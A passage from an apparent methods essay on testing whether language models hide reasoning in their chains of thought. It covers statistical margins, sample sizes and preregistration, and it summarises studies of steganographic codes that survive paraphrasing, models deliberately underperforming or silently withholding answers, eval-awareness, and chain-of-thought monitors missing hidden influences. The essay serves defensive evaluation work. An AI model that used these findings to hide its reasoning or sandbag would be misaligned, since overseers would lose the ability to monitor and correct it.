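They object that a new treatment only has to beat zero to count as superior, but has to be worse by more than the margin to count as inferior. This is a fair criticism of the labels, and evaluators can address it by reporting whether the interval excludes zero. The result in the running example, for example, is better described as "reassuring, with a detectable drop" than as "reassuring".

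### Who bears the burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until the data contradict it. If the null hypothesis is that paraphrasing makes no difference, a weak test benefits the developer. Suppose paraphrasing lowers a model's score by 5 points, more than the margin allows. With 100 questions and about 8% discordant pairs, a test for a difference would miss that drop more than half the time.

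If the null hypothesis is that the drop is at least 4.6 points, the developer has to collect enough data to reject it. On 100 questions, even an observed drop of zero would have an upper limit of 5.5 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

EPA (2024), a training course on waste water from the US environmental regulator, describes the same reversal. Laboratories expose small organisms to the discharge and compare them with a control group. An older method presumes that the discharge is harmless unless the organisms do significantly worse than the controls. Under a method that the agency introduced in 2010, the discharge is presumed toxic unless the permit holder shows that the organisms do at least 75% as well as the controls in long-term tests, or 80% in short-term ones. This gives the holder of a clean discharge a reason to run careful tests, because noisy data make it harder to show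 that the discharge is safe.

Either choice exposes someone to error. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (van der Voet, Perry and colleagues, 2011) uses two terms from quality inspection to describe these errors for genetically modified crops. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a crop that differs too much from ordinary varieties, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting an acceptable one. The paper adds that risk managers, not statisticians, should choose the confidence level.

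For hidden reasoning, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because the developer controls the number of questions and a wrong reassurance harms people who had no say in the test. Some safe models will therefore fail to get a reassuring result the first time.

### After an inconclusive result

A developer with an inconclusive result should act as though hidden reasoning might be material until it gets a conclusive one. That means leaving the paraphrase test out of its safety case and keeping the safeguards that don't depend on reading the chain of thought. It could then run the test on more questions or fix whatever made it noisy.

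Van der Voet and colleagues call an inconclusive result "equivalence more likely than not" if the best estimate falls inside the equivalence limits, and "non-equivalence more likely than not" if it falls outside them. They suggest that both kinds may need further safety evaluation. The distinction helps evaluators decide what to investigate first. After a 2-point drop with an upper limit of 5.6, they mainly need more test questions, while after a 6-point drop with a lower limit of 4, someone should read the paraphrases straight away. Treating "equivalence more likely than not" as a pass would undo the reversed burden of proof, because a developer could reach that category with a small test and a little luck.

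### Two lines instead of one

A single margin works badly for models whose true drop is close to it. If the true drop is 4.5 points, almost no test of practical size will show that it is below 4.6, and the developer may keep getting inconclusive results. A single margin also gives drops of 0.2 and 4 points the same result if the test is precise enough.

The two margins already derived for the running example can serve as two lines:

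| 95% interval for the drop | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 1 point | Relies on chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Entirely below 4.6 points, but not below 1 | Relies on it for now and investigates the drop |
| Includes 4.6 points | Stops relying on it until a larger test is done |
| Entirely above 4.6 points | Stops relying on it and treats hidden reasoning as material |

The running example falls in the second row, so staff would read the 50 chains of thought whose paraphrases led to new errors. This is more sensible than ignoring a detectable drop or withdrawing the model.

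EPA also has a second threshold. A discharge that passes the main test still counts as having the potential to breach water-quality standards if the organisms do more than 10% worse than the controls in even one valid test. The difference need not be statistically significant, which is reasonable for a threshold whose only consequence is closer attention.

The drawback of two lines is that the developer has to justify both and can easily leave a model in the second row indefinitely. Setting a deadline for the investigation beforehand would help prevent that delay.

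### How many questions

Before the test, the evaluator should work out how many questions would give a good chance of a reassuring result if the model deserves one. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. For paired questions:

> questions needed = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (discordant share − true drop²) ÷ (margin − true drop)²

All the quantities are proportions, so 4.6 points is 0.046. The 1.96 limits the chance of false reassurance to 2.5% when the true drop equals the margin, and the 1.28 gives 90% power. With 8% discordant pairs, as in the running example, the formula gives these numbers:

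| Margin | True drop | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 points | 0 | about 400 |
| 4.6 points | 2 points | about 1,240 |
| 4.6 points | 4 points | about 22,900 |
| 1 point | 0 | about 8,400 |

Planning for a true drop of zero is optimistic, because a paraphraser that garbles 4% of the chains of thought would lower the score in the running example by about 2 points even without hidden reasoning. The evaluator would then have about an 83% chance of reassurance with the 1,000 questions in the running example, and less than a 50% chance with only 400. With a 1-point margin, no number of questions would be enough, because the true drop would exceed the margin, so the evaluator would need a better paraphraser first.

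The share of discordant pairs matters as much as the margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. The typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in score. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, yet in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. Question difficulty matters much less. Singh estimates that a typical comparison needs 749 questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, to show equivalence within 2 points, but 2,164 from the easier MMLU, because compression changes more of the answers on MMLU.

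Singh's sample sizes are too low. The formula behind them is meant to give 80% power, but it accounts for failure at only one of the two margins, and an equivalence test can fail at either. If the true difference is zero, the actual power is 60%, and reaching 80% requires nearly 40% more questions. The formula for the paraphrase test doesn't have this problem because a non-inferiority test has only one margin.

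Pairing saves more questions when the two conditions agree more often. Without pairing, the running example would need about 1,600 questions per condition instead of 400. For compressed models, Singh reports savings of 2.3-fold to 14.7-fold, depending on the benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median saving of 2.15-fold across 40 pairs of models. An evaluator can estimate the discordant share from a pilot on a few hundred separate questions, and should plan for a somewhat higher share in case the pilot's estimate is too low.

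### Related questions and repeated answers

These formulas assume independent questions, so they need correcting if the 1,000 questions are 100 problems with ten variants each. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows in simulations that ignoring such clusters underestimates the uncertainty. Its correction adds up the results within each cluster and calculates the standard error from how much these totals vary. The correction also covers paired non-inferiority tests.

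For planning, a rough version is enough when the clusters are of equal size:

> multiply the questions needed by 1 + (variants per problem − 1) × correlation between variants

The correlation is between changes in the answers, not between the answers themselves. If this correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8 and the standard error in the running example rises from 0.89 to 1.49 points. The upper limit becomes 4.9 points, so a result that had looked reassuring is inconclusive.

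Asking the same question several times creates a similar problem. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and treats them as a million independent observations, although the experiment was run only once. Likewise, five answers to each of 1,000 questions are not 5,000 independent observations. The evaluator should average each question's five answers in each condition, then analyse the 1,000 differences between conditions.

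Repetition does help if the model often changes its answer at random. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in the running example comes from this randomness and the rest from real differences between questions. Collecting five answers per question in each condition would cut the standard error from 0.89 to about 0.56 points, but getting it below about 0.45 would require new questions, however many times the existing ones were repeated.

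### Several tests at once

An evaluator who runs many tests will eventually get a false result by chance. If 20 independent tests each have a 2.5% chance of giving false reassurance, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%.

Whether running several tests calls for a multiple-comparisons correction depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a model passed on mathematics, coding *and* science, no correction is necessary, because the model must pass every test and a single lucky result can't produce that. But requiring a pass on every test lowers the overall power. With five independent tests at 90% power each, a good model passes all of them only 59% of the time, so each test needs more questions.

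A developer that tests several subjects and makes a claim about whichever ones pass needs to correct for the number of tests, commonly with Holm's method. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each test, which is the chance of a result at least as favourable if the true drop equalled the margin, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests and an overall limit of 2.5%, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.625% (a quarter of the limit), the next below 0.83% (a third), then 1.25% and 2.5%. The evaluator stops at the first failure, and the remaining tests fail too.

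The correction can change whether a result passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed coding models of four sizes on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points. After Holm's correction, the p-value for one size was below 0.001, but the p-values for two others were 0.051, just above the usual 5% limit. At least one of these two sizes would have passed without the correction. The evidence at 0.051 is nearly the same as at 0.049, but a developer that makes an exception here will find it hard to refuse the next one.

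Comparing one interval with two margins needs no correction. If the interval contains the true drop, the verdicts against both margins are sound.

### Looking at the data early

Checking the results as they come in also makes false reassurance more likely. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 questions, calculates the interval after every 200 and stops as soon as the whole interval falls below the margin. If the true drop equals the margin, the chance of false reassurance rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Running 1,000 questions and then adding another 1,000 if the result is inconclusive raises it to about 4%.

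The evaluator can plan for early looks by using wider intervals. The simplest correction divides the 2.5% equally among the looks, so with two looks each gets 1.25%, and the evaluator uses 2.24 standard errors instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming method, common in clinical trials, reserves nearly all of the 2.5% for the last look. With two evenly spaced looks, it uses about 2.80 standard errors at the first and 1.98 at the second.

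In the running example, if the first 500 questions showed the same 2-point drop, the upper limit would be 5.5 points, so the test would continue. At 1,000 questions, the limit would be 3.8 points, compared with 3.7 without the early look. Because inconclusive results are common, most evaluators would benefit from planning a second batch of questions from the start, even though the early look raises the limit slightly.

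Stopping early because the result looks *alarming* is less worrying. It can produce more false alarms, but it doesn't raise the chance of false reassurance. A developer that sees accuracy collapse after 200 questions has good reason to start investigating.

### Choosing questions by their effect

When an evaluator keeps only the questions on which changing the prompt or the reasoning made a difference, some qualify by luck. *The random analyst* (2026) relates this to the "winner's curse" and notes that evaluating the selected analysis on independent data removes the problem.

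The problem is serious for the hint tests that Guan and colleagues use to measure monitorability. Suppose that on every question a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 40% without it. The evaluator samples 18 responses in each condition and keeps a question only if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. About a quarter of the questions pass, and their average observed effect is about 40 points, twice the true effect of 20 points.

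Using the selected data would make a good monitor look bad. The hint causes a third of the hinted answers, but in the selected data it would appear to cause about 57%. A monitor that flagged exactly the third that the hint caused would score about 0.6 instead of 1.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' two-stage fix. The company collected 30 responses per question in each condition and split them at random, using 18 to decide whether to keep the question and the other 12 to calculate the score. Luck in the first group does not affect the second, so in the example above the 12 scoring responses would show an average effect of 20 points again.

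The procedure then loses some of this benefit, because Reflection AI also drops any question whose effect in the second group is zero or negative, which again selects on the observed effect. In the example, this would remove about a fifth of the remaining questions and raise the average effect from 20 points to about 27. Adding up the effects over all the retained questions before dividing would avoid the problem of zero and negative values without dropping any more questions.

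Reflection AI gives no score when fewer than 10% of questions show a reliable effect. Its prompts rarely made GLM-5.3-Flash, the model it used for comparison, deliberately underperform, so it has no figure for how well a monitor detects this behavior in that model. Leaving the score blank is better than calculating one from a few questions that showed an effect by chance.

Selection can distort a paraphrase test too. Suppose an evaluator keeps only the questions the model got right with its own reasoning, then paraphrases the first part of each chain of thought and lets the model finish. The original score is 100% because the evaluator dropped every question the model got wrong. Some of the right answers were lucky, so the score would fall on a second attempt even without paraphrasing, and the evaluator could mistake this drop for a sign of encoded reasoning. The evaluator can make the comparison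 fair by also having the model finish from the original openings.

### Reporting the tightest margin

Instead of choosing a margin, an evaluator can report the smallest one that the data would have met:

> tightest supported margin = observed drop + (1.96 × standard error) = 3.7 points

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested whether language models notice changes to their own internal activity. The study altered the activity in some runs, left it alone in others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. It measured the chance that a model's report would rank an altered run above an unaltered one, which is 50% for guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was 50.07%, and the data could rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points.

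The study's stated reason is that this "removes the choice" of margin from the researchers. It also avoids a weakness of ordinary significance tests, which in a sample that large can detect effects far too small to matter. The approach works well here because hardly anyone would consider an advantage of 0.15 points useful for detecting anything.

The choice of margin matters more with a paraphrase drop. An upper bound of 3.7 points is reassuring against a margin of 4.6 but inconclusive against a margin of 1, and a developer that hasn't committed to either can pick the one that suits it. Without a margin, the evaluator also can't work out how many questions to run, so the bound may depend more on how many questions the budget allowed than on how the model behaves.

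*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* reports both verdicts based on its 2-point margin and the tightest margin for each pair of systems. It also estimates that reaching 80% power would have required test sets about four to seven times larger, even if the true difference were zero.

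## Showing that the test could have found hidden reasoning

Suppose paraphrasing a model's reasoning lowers its accuracy by only 2 points. Either the model doesn't rely on content hidden in the wording, or it does and the paraphrase left that content intact. Testing more questions can't distinguish these explanations, because it only makes the estimate of the drop more precise. Drug trials without a placebo group face the same problem, known as a lack of assay sensitivity, and so does any safety test that would give the same result if the risk were higher. The evaluator therefore has to show beforehand that the procedure produces a large drop in accuracy when a model depends on hidden content.

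### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hiding reasoning in the style or layout of its maths. He took 10,000 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the base model (the model before it learned to reason at length) on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies scored almost the same on 1,500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Anthropic later repeated this design on Mythos Preview.

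The experiment also showed that good performance depended on reasoning, which added more than 50 points. Copies that learned to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 first, did badly.

Some of the other results were harder to interpret. When the paraphraser reworded each chain of thought in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, the model trained on the paraphrases did slightly worse. In the main experiment, but not in this one, Roger had removed paraphrases whose length differed too much from the original, so the comparison isn't exact. Roger also deleted words at random and trained a weaker model on what remained. Deleting 5% of the words lowered the model's score slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Roger called this result ambiguous, because damaged text may simply be hard for a model to imitate.

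Roger listed several ways the main result could mislead. The paraphraser might leave a code in place or replace it with an equivalent one. An unusual style could make the paraphrases harder to learn from, which would look like a code when there was none. Roger also agreed that a Claude model wasn't the ideal paraphraser, since it might recognise and keep a code it shared with the newer model, but thought this very unlikely.

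In a discussion of the results, Roger made a rough calculation that every paraphrase test needs:

> largest hidden contribution = observed drop ÷ share of the code that paraphrasing removes

Roger assumed that paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of any code, so hidden reasoning contributed at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 points. That seemed tolerable compared with the 50 points that reasoning added. A gap of about 5 points on a future model would have worried Roger a great deal.

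The 20% figure is a weak point because it is a guess based on reading the paraphrases. In the running example, the drop could be as large as 3.7 points. If the paraphraser removes only 20% of a code, the hidden contribution could be almost 19 points, four times the margin of 4.6. For that limit to fall within the margin, the paraphraser would have to remove just over 80% of any code. The formula also assumes that the loss is proportional to the share removed, but Roger pointed out that a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit.

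### The case against paraphrase tests

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that Roger's method can't support a conclusion, whatever the result. (Steganography is the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking text.) If the two copies score the same, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have destroyed a code or damaged ordinary content that the model needed.

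The paper supports this with an experiment on planted codes. The researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, secretly encode the applicant's nationality in each summary, and decide the loan from that summary. They rigged the data so that nationality determined the right decision. A model that could read the code scored 100%, while one that used only the applicant's finances could reach about 70%. They planted six codes, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning of the summaries.

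They then tried two paraphrasers. The lighter one used instructions adapted from Roger's, and the heavier one had instructions to disrupt anything that might carry a code but keep the facts. The table gives the model's accuracy after paraphrasing for both codes of each kind.

| Where the code was | Lighter paraphraser | Heavier paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
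| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The lighter paraphraser fully disrupted only one of the six codes. The heavier one did much better against codes that used formatting and wording, but it damaged the content of 16% of the sampled summaries, compared with 3% for the lighter one. In one case, the heavier paraphraser described annual expenses as monthly, which made them 12 times too high.

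This damage was easy to miss in the overall score. On summaries with no code, the heavier paraphraser lowered a second model's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%. The model's accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications that deserved rejection but rose from 71% to 74% on the rest, because vaguer summaries made applicants look better.

Paraphrasing doesn't remove a code carried by the meaning of the text, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep the meaning. A better paraphraser won't fix this, so a developer whose model passes a paraphrase test should claim only that the model doesn't rely on information hidden in wording or formatting.

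The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often. The researchers trained the model on examples of each code, and a code that a model develops by itself may be messier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also leave more room for slanted meaning than maths does. The criticism is convincing against a paraphrase test run without controls, which is how developers have used it so far, but much weaker if the evaluator has measured how much of a code the paraphraser removes and how much content it damages. The paper's planted codes are a good way to measure both.

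### Replacing the text without retraining

Some of the criticism applies only to retraining. A fresh copy may never learn to read a code from a limited number of examples, or it may find paraphrases harder to learn from for reasons unrelated to any code. Neither problem arises when the evaluator gives the paraphrase to the model that wrote the original, since that model can already read its own code if it has one. Schulz accepts that being able to paraphrase a model's reasoning in use without losing performance gives a developer some confidence that the model isn't encoding anything.

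The doubts about the paraphraser apply fully to the loan experiment. It was a replacement test too, because the model read the paraphrased summaries without further training.

Replacement can also distract a model, because it introduces interruptions and strange text. In an exploratory test, Roger asked the model to split its thoughts into labelled blocks, and its accuracy on MATH fell by 7 points even though none of the text was paraphrased. An evaluator with a 4.6-point margin could have mistaken that drop for hidden reasoning. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by putting the original text through the same blocks and interruptions, then measuring the paraphrase drop from that score instead of from an undisturbed run.

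The steganography paper proposes a different test, which doesn't need a paraphraser. It compares how much the original text helps the tested model with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability:

> steganographic gap = tested model's gain from the text − trusted model's gain from the text

If the text contains a private code, only the tested model should benefit from it. The test found gaps of 27 to 52 points for all six planted codes, including the two carried in the text's meaning, which paraphrasing missed. The test can also raise false alarms. With one of the formatting codes, the trusted model scored only 48%, partly because it wasn't used to the style of the summaries. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, it scored 65%, and about a third of the apparent gap disappeared. A developer could reasonably run this test alongside paraphrasing, since the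 two fail for different reasons.

### Models with known defects

A positive control is a model that the evaluator knows is reasoning covertly. If the test doesn't detect the hidden reasoning in that model, a negative result on another model is only weak evidence that the other model has none.

Liu and colleagues built such models in February 2026 to check whether their three measures detect the intended defects. They started from Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, and trained copies on 5,000 examples from each of three puzzles. One copy learned to write its reasoning in a fixed code. A second learned to write about an unrelated puzzle while silently solving the real one. A third received the answer in the question, so its reasoning could only be post-hoc. They also trained a healthy copy on ordinary reasoning.

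As intended, removing the reasoning text exposed post-hoc reasoning, paraphrasing it exposed encoded reasoning, and replacing it with unrelated text exposed silent reasoning. But these signals appeared at different stages of training, and on one puzzle the sign of encoded reasoning was clearest early and later faded. The models with encoded or silent reasoning also had trouble staying accurate, and when a control gets few answers right, changing its text can't lower its accuracy much.

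These were fairly easy cases. The post-hoc model still had the answer in its prompt when the researchers removed its reasoning, whereas a real model would have to work it out. The code replaced numbers and key terms throughout the text, so almost any rewriting would disturb it. As the loan experiment shows, a paraphraser that breaks an obvious code may miss a subtle one.

The control should therefore be about as hard to detect as the smallest problem that matters. Suppose coded reasoning raises a control's score by 50 points. A paraphraser that removed only a fifth of that gain would still cause a 10-point drop, and the evaluator would conclude that the test works. In a real model that gains 10 points from coded reasoning, the same paraphraser would cause only a 2-point drop. An evaluator can weaken a strong control by using its coded reasoning on a fifth of the questions and ordinary reasoning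 on the rest, which reduces a 50-point gain to 10 points overall.

For the running example, an evaluator could register this requirement:

> The real test counts only if the same paraphraser, number of questions and analysis produce an alarming result on the control (a 95% interval entirely above 4.6 points) and a reassuring result on a healthy copy.

The requirement for the healthy copy detects a paraphraser that makes every model fail because it loses content. With 1,000 questions and about 14% of answers changing, the control needs a true drop of about 8.4 points to have a 90% chance of meeting its requirement. If the control's code adds 10 points to its score, the paraphraser has to remove most of that gain.

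The control also replaces Roger's guess with a measurement. Because the evaluator planted the code, they can remove it exactly and measure how much accuracy it adds. Suppose it adds 10 points, and paraphrasing lowers the control's accuracy by 10 points and the healthy copy's by 1. Subtracting the healthy copy's drop from the control's leaves 9 points, so paraphrasing removed 90% of the code's benefit. Dividing the real model's upper limit of 3.7 points by 0.9 gives just over 4 points, which is still inside the margin.

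A small model's code may not resemble the one a leading model would develop, so a developer should train its control from the model it wants to test, or from a close relative. It should also use several kinds of code. Even then, a test that detects the planted codes has only been shown to detect codes like them.

For tests that remove the reasoning, evaluators can use a control based on a mathematical result. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any model can reach in a fixed number of passes through its layers. On some problems, such as combining a long series of elements from certain algebraic groups, the ceiling is no better than guessing. Small models trained on these problems solved them at every length tested with a chain of thought, and fell to chance without it. If a model beats chance on very long versions after the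 evaluator has supposedly removed its reasoning, some of the reasoning has probably leaked into the test. Short versions don't work as a control, because a model with enough layers can solve them in one pass.

### Other false causes of large and small gaps

A control can reveal that something is wrong with a test without revealing what. The table lists the most likely causes.

| Cause | Effect on the result | Sign | Check |
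|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser loses content | Paraphrase drop too large | Changed figures or units where new errors appear | See whether a trusted model loses as much accuracy from the paraphrases |
| Model underperforms on purpose | Score without reasoning too low, reliance gap too large | Scores below those of weaker models, or below chance | Train the model on the task and test it again |
| Unfamiliar format | Score without reasoning too low, reliance gap too large | Long or unusable replies | Try the same format on questions that need no reasoning |
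| Model reasons in its answer | Score without reasoning too high, reliance gap too small | Replies longer than an answer needs | Write the start of the reply and limit its length |
| Text already states the answer | Paraphrase drop too small | Accuracy survives when the sentences are out of order | Cut the end of the text and let the model finish |
| Easy questions | Reliance gap too small | High score without reasoning | Choose questions the model rarely gets right without reasoning |

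The unfamiliar format is probably the easiest to overlook, because a reply in the wrong format and a wrong answer both count as errors. An evaluator should report unusable replies separately and calculate the gap both with and without them. Dropping them without comment is risky, since the remaining questions may be easier for the model.

He and colleagues found that erasing the chain of thought lowered open models' scores on competition maths by between 52 and 82 points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower scores, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered them as much as erasing the whole chain. The model can read the answer off a finished chain with its sentences in almost any order, so it is safer to paraphrase only the beginning, as Lanham and colleagues did.

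Their idea of a ceiling also explains why easy questions give small gaps. If a model can solve a task in a single pass, it can do well without writing anything down, even when it reasons openly on harder tasks. Very hard questions also give small gaps, because reasoning barely helps on them.

### Models that hold back

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause to rule out, because the model may be working against the evaluator. A model can hold back selectively without writing down a plan. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to solve multiplication problems but to reply "N/A" whenever the answer was an odd number. With no written reasoning, it withheld 33.5% of the answers it should have. With filler, it withheld 44.5%, and it was as accurate as before on the problems it answered. With more complicated rules, it withheld 10% at most. So this model could apply a very simple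 rule silently, though not reliably, and later models may well do better.

Training on the task is the most direct check for whether a model is holding back, because a model that already has the ability should improve quickly. The steganographic gap also makes holding back harder, because a model that ignored its own reasoning would attract attention. To avoid this, the model would have to benefit from the text about as much as the trusted model does. Evaluators can make this difficult by not revealing which trusted model they use, or by using several.

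An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also look for hidden reasoning directly. Brauer and colleagues did this with filler and recovered intermediate values with 82–94% accuracy. Their tasks broke down into clear steps and their models were trying to answer, so the method may do worse on less structured tasks or on a model that is holding back.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest series of computations a model can run without passing through readable text. A developer can calculate this depth from the model's design before training starts, so the model can't affect the result by underperforming. In open models, the depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. The paper also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current leading models is within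 a factor of two of GPT-4's. The measure ignores most effects of training, so two models with the same depth could differ a lot in the reasoning they do silently. It is more useful as a warning that a new design has made silent reasoning much easier than as a substitute for testing.

### When the model needs its reasoning and the monitor still fails

Even a test with good controls measures only whether the answer depends on the model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model can depend on its written reasoning and still leave out something that influenced the answer.

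The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. To measure the influence of a detail such as the patient's sex, they removed it from the record and checked how much less often the model reached the right diagnosis. They generated up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of a record. They counted only cases where the detail changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points and where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. Post-hoc reasoning can't explain these cases, because the model had no answer to justify until it had reasoned.

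The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. Either was almost never presented as a factor in the reasoning. On a second medical dataset, the model often did not acknowledge the influence of age and sex.

The model may have reasoned openly about everything else and added the influence of the patient's sex only at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this by inserting the detail only after the model had settled on its answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked by shifting the reasoning, though it never appeared there.

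The study has limits. The largest model it tested had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Taking a patient's sex into account in a diagnosis isn't misconduct, though a harmful bias could influence the reasoning in the same way. A language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged each detail, but its judgments matched human labels at least 93% of the time. A model that called every detail influential would also get a perfect score.

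A model with such a bias could pass every reliance test. Its reliance gap would be large, filler wouldn't help it, and a paraphrase would do no damage because the paraphrase would leave out the same factor as the original.

Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when the harmful part of the reasoning takes many consecutive steps. This fits earlier experiments by Emmons and others, in which models had to reason at length about what they were hiding and monitors caught nearly all of it. Nobody has established how many steps are enough. A long sabotage plan probably has enough, but a slight preference for one supplier, or for approving code written by a copy of the same model, probably doesn't. A developer that wants to rely on monitoring for biases like these should plant some and count how many its monitor catches.

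## Writing the registration and keeping to it

An evaluator who has already seen the results can usually find a respectable analysis that gives the answer they want. In the running example, the interval for the paraphrase drop is 0.3 to 3.7 points, which is reassuring if the margin is 5 points but inconclusive if it is 3.

Other choices can also affect the verdict. The result is reassuring if a 5% limit means 5 percentage points of accuracy, but inconclusive if it means 5% more wrong answers, which is only 1 point. If the questions cover five subjects, with 200 questions each, then more than half the time at least one subject will show no drop by chance alone, and the evaluator can build the report around that subject. The evaluator could also read the 50 paraphrases that led to new errors and discard 20 of them as badly done. The drop would then vanish, because nobody had looked as closely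 at the 30 paraphrases that led to new right answers.

An honest evaluator can do any of these things, since each has a plausible reason. Registration requires the evaluator to choose before anyone knows which answer each choice favours, though it doesn't improve a badly chosen margin.

### Claims with no margin

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then say it performs as well as the original. This is the same kind of claim as saying that paraphrasing does no harm. In August 2026, Singh audited 17 such claims from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation, and dropped one because the quotation attributed to its source did not appear there. None of the other 16 claims had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words, such as "negligible". The other six included numbers, but these were measured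 results, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept.

Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and thinks several are very probably correct. But the sources gave no margin, so Singh had to choose one, and used 2 points. With that margin, 10 of the 11 claims that gave enough information came from large enough tests, although Singh's formula for the number of questions is too lenient. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had enough questions for a 3-point margin but not for a margin of 1 or 2 points. Singh couldn't assess the other five claims. Two of these came from some of the most cited work in the field, which presented its main evidence as a chart with no readable numbers.

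Sixteen sources are too few to show how common the problem is. But a developer might prefer not to name a margin, because doing so could mean having to call a difference "inconclusive" rather than "negligible". When Singh applied the 2-point margin to public comparisons of compressed models with their originals, 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones were inconclusive, meaning that they showed no detectable difference but had too few questions to show equivalence.

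Some AI researchers do fix their margins first, as Abbasloo and Cheng did with their 5 points. *PRISM* reports that its 7-point margin came from a reviewer after the main outcomes were known, but it also used a limit that was set in advance. To protect a model's ordinary use of tools, the researchers allowed a change to its internal activity only if the change lowered accuracy on a validation set by at most 5 points. They applied this limit to every model before the final test, where no change lowered accuracy by more than 2.84 points. *PRISM*'s 5-point limit deserves more trust than its 7-point margin because it could have ruled out an intervention that the researchers wanted to use.

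### Registrations that changed a conclusion

Registration is most useful when it forces researchers to give up a finding. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) examined whether models refuse more requests because they have written in their chain of thought that they are being evaluated. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered each prompt with and without a note announcing an evaluation. On some safety prompts, the note led the model to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. With the note, refusals rose 22 points more on those prompts than on prompts where the model never mentioned the evaluation, with an interval from 1 to 43 points.

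This finding depended on which remarks counted as a mention. Jonnalagadda had revised the list of categories after comparing an automated judge with human labels, and the same data didn't support the finding under the original list. The revision was well founded, because the human labels showed that the original list excluded a reliable category and included an unreliable one. But a well-founded choice can still produce a false result when the researcher makes it partway through an analysis.

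Jonnalagadda then registered a repeat on 200 new prompts. Under the registered rule, the finding would count as a false positive if the interval included zero and the estimate was below 5 points. The estimate was −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to 13.9, and Jonnalagadda withdrew the claim. The rule arguably made it too easy to declare a false positive, since the new data still allow an effect of up to 13.9 points. Ruling out an effect that matters would require a margin. But without the rule, Jonnalagadda could easily have kept the claim by combining the two samples or revising the categories again.

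A registered repeat can also support a finding that readers had good reason to doubt. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tested whether a model's stored memories preserve how certain a claim was. The first ten claims showed no effect, and the researchers then wrote fifty more that did. They recognised that they might have tuned the new claims to get the result, so they wrote another sixty and published them with a prediction before running the test. They committed to changing the headline claim to "NOT SHOWN" if the result was not significant at the usual 5% level, and to reporting that their prediction of the effect's size had failed if the average fell outside the range of 8 to 25 points. The result met both criteria.

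Predictions also make small effects easier to interpret. Abbasloo and Cheng predicted in their registration that their training would barely change one model, Qwen3 14B, because it had almost no room to improve. Its accuracy after a challenge rose by 2.3 points, compared with 5.6 to 15.1 for three other models. The same explanation would have been less convincing if they had offered it only after seeing the results.

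### Publishing the deviations

Researchers rarely follow a registration exactly, so they should list where they departed from it. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models withhold from patients medical information that they would give to a doctor. A table in its appendix lists, for each of eight hypotheses, the registered test, the test as run, and any deviation.

One deviation from the registration changed a result. The registration required Gringras to exclude blank replies, but the main analysis counted them as the most harmful kind of omission. All six models exceeded the registered limit for harmful omissions in that analysis, but only five did in the registered one. Gringras also used 540 pilot scores, out of 785 in total, although the registration ruled out pilot data.

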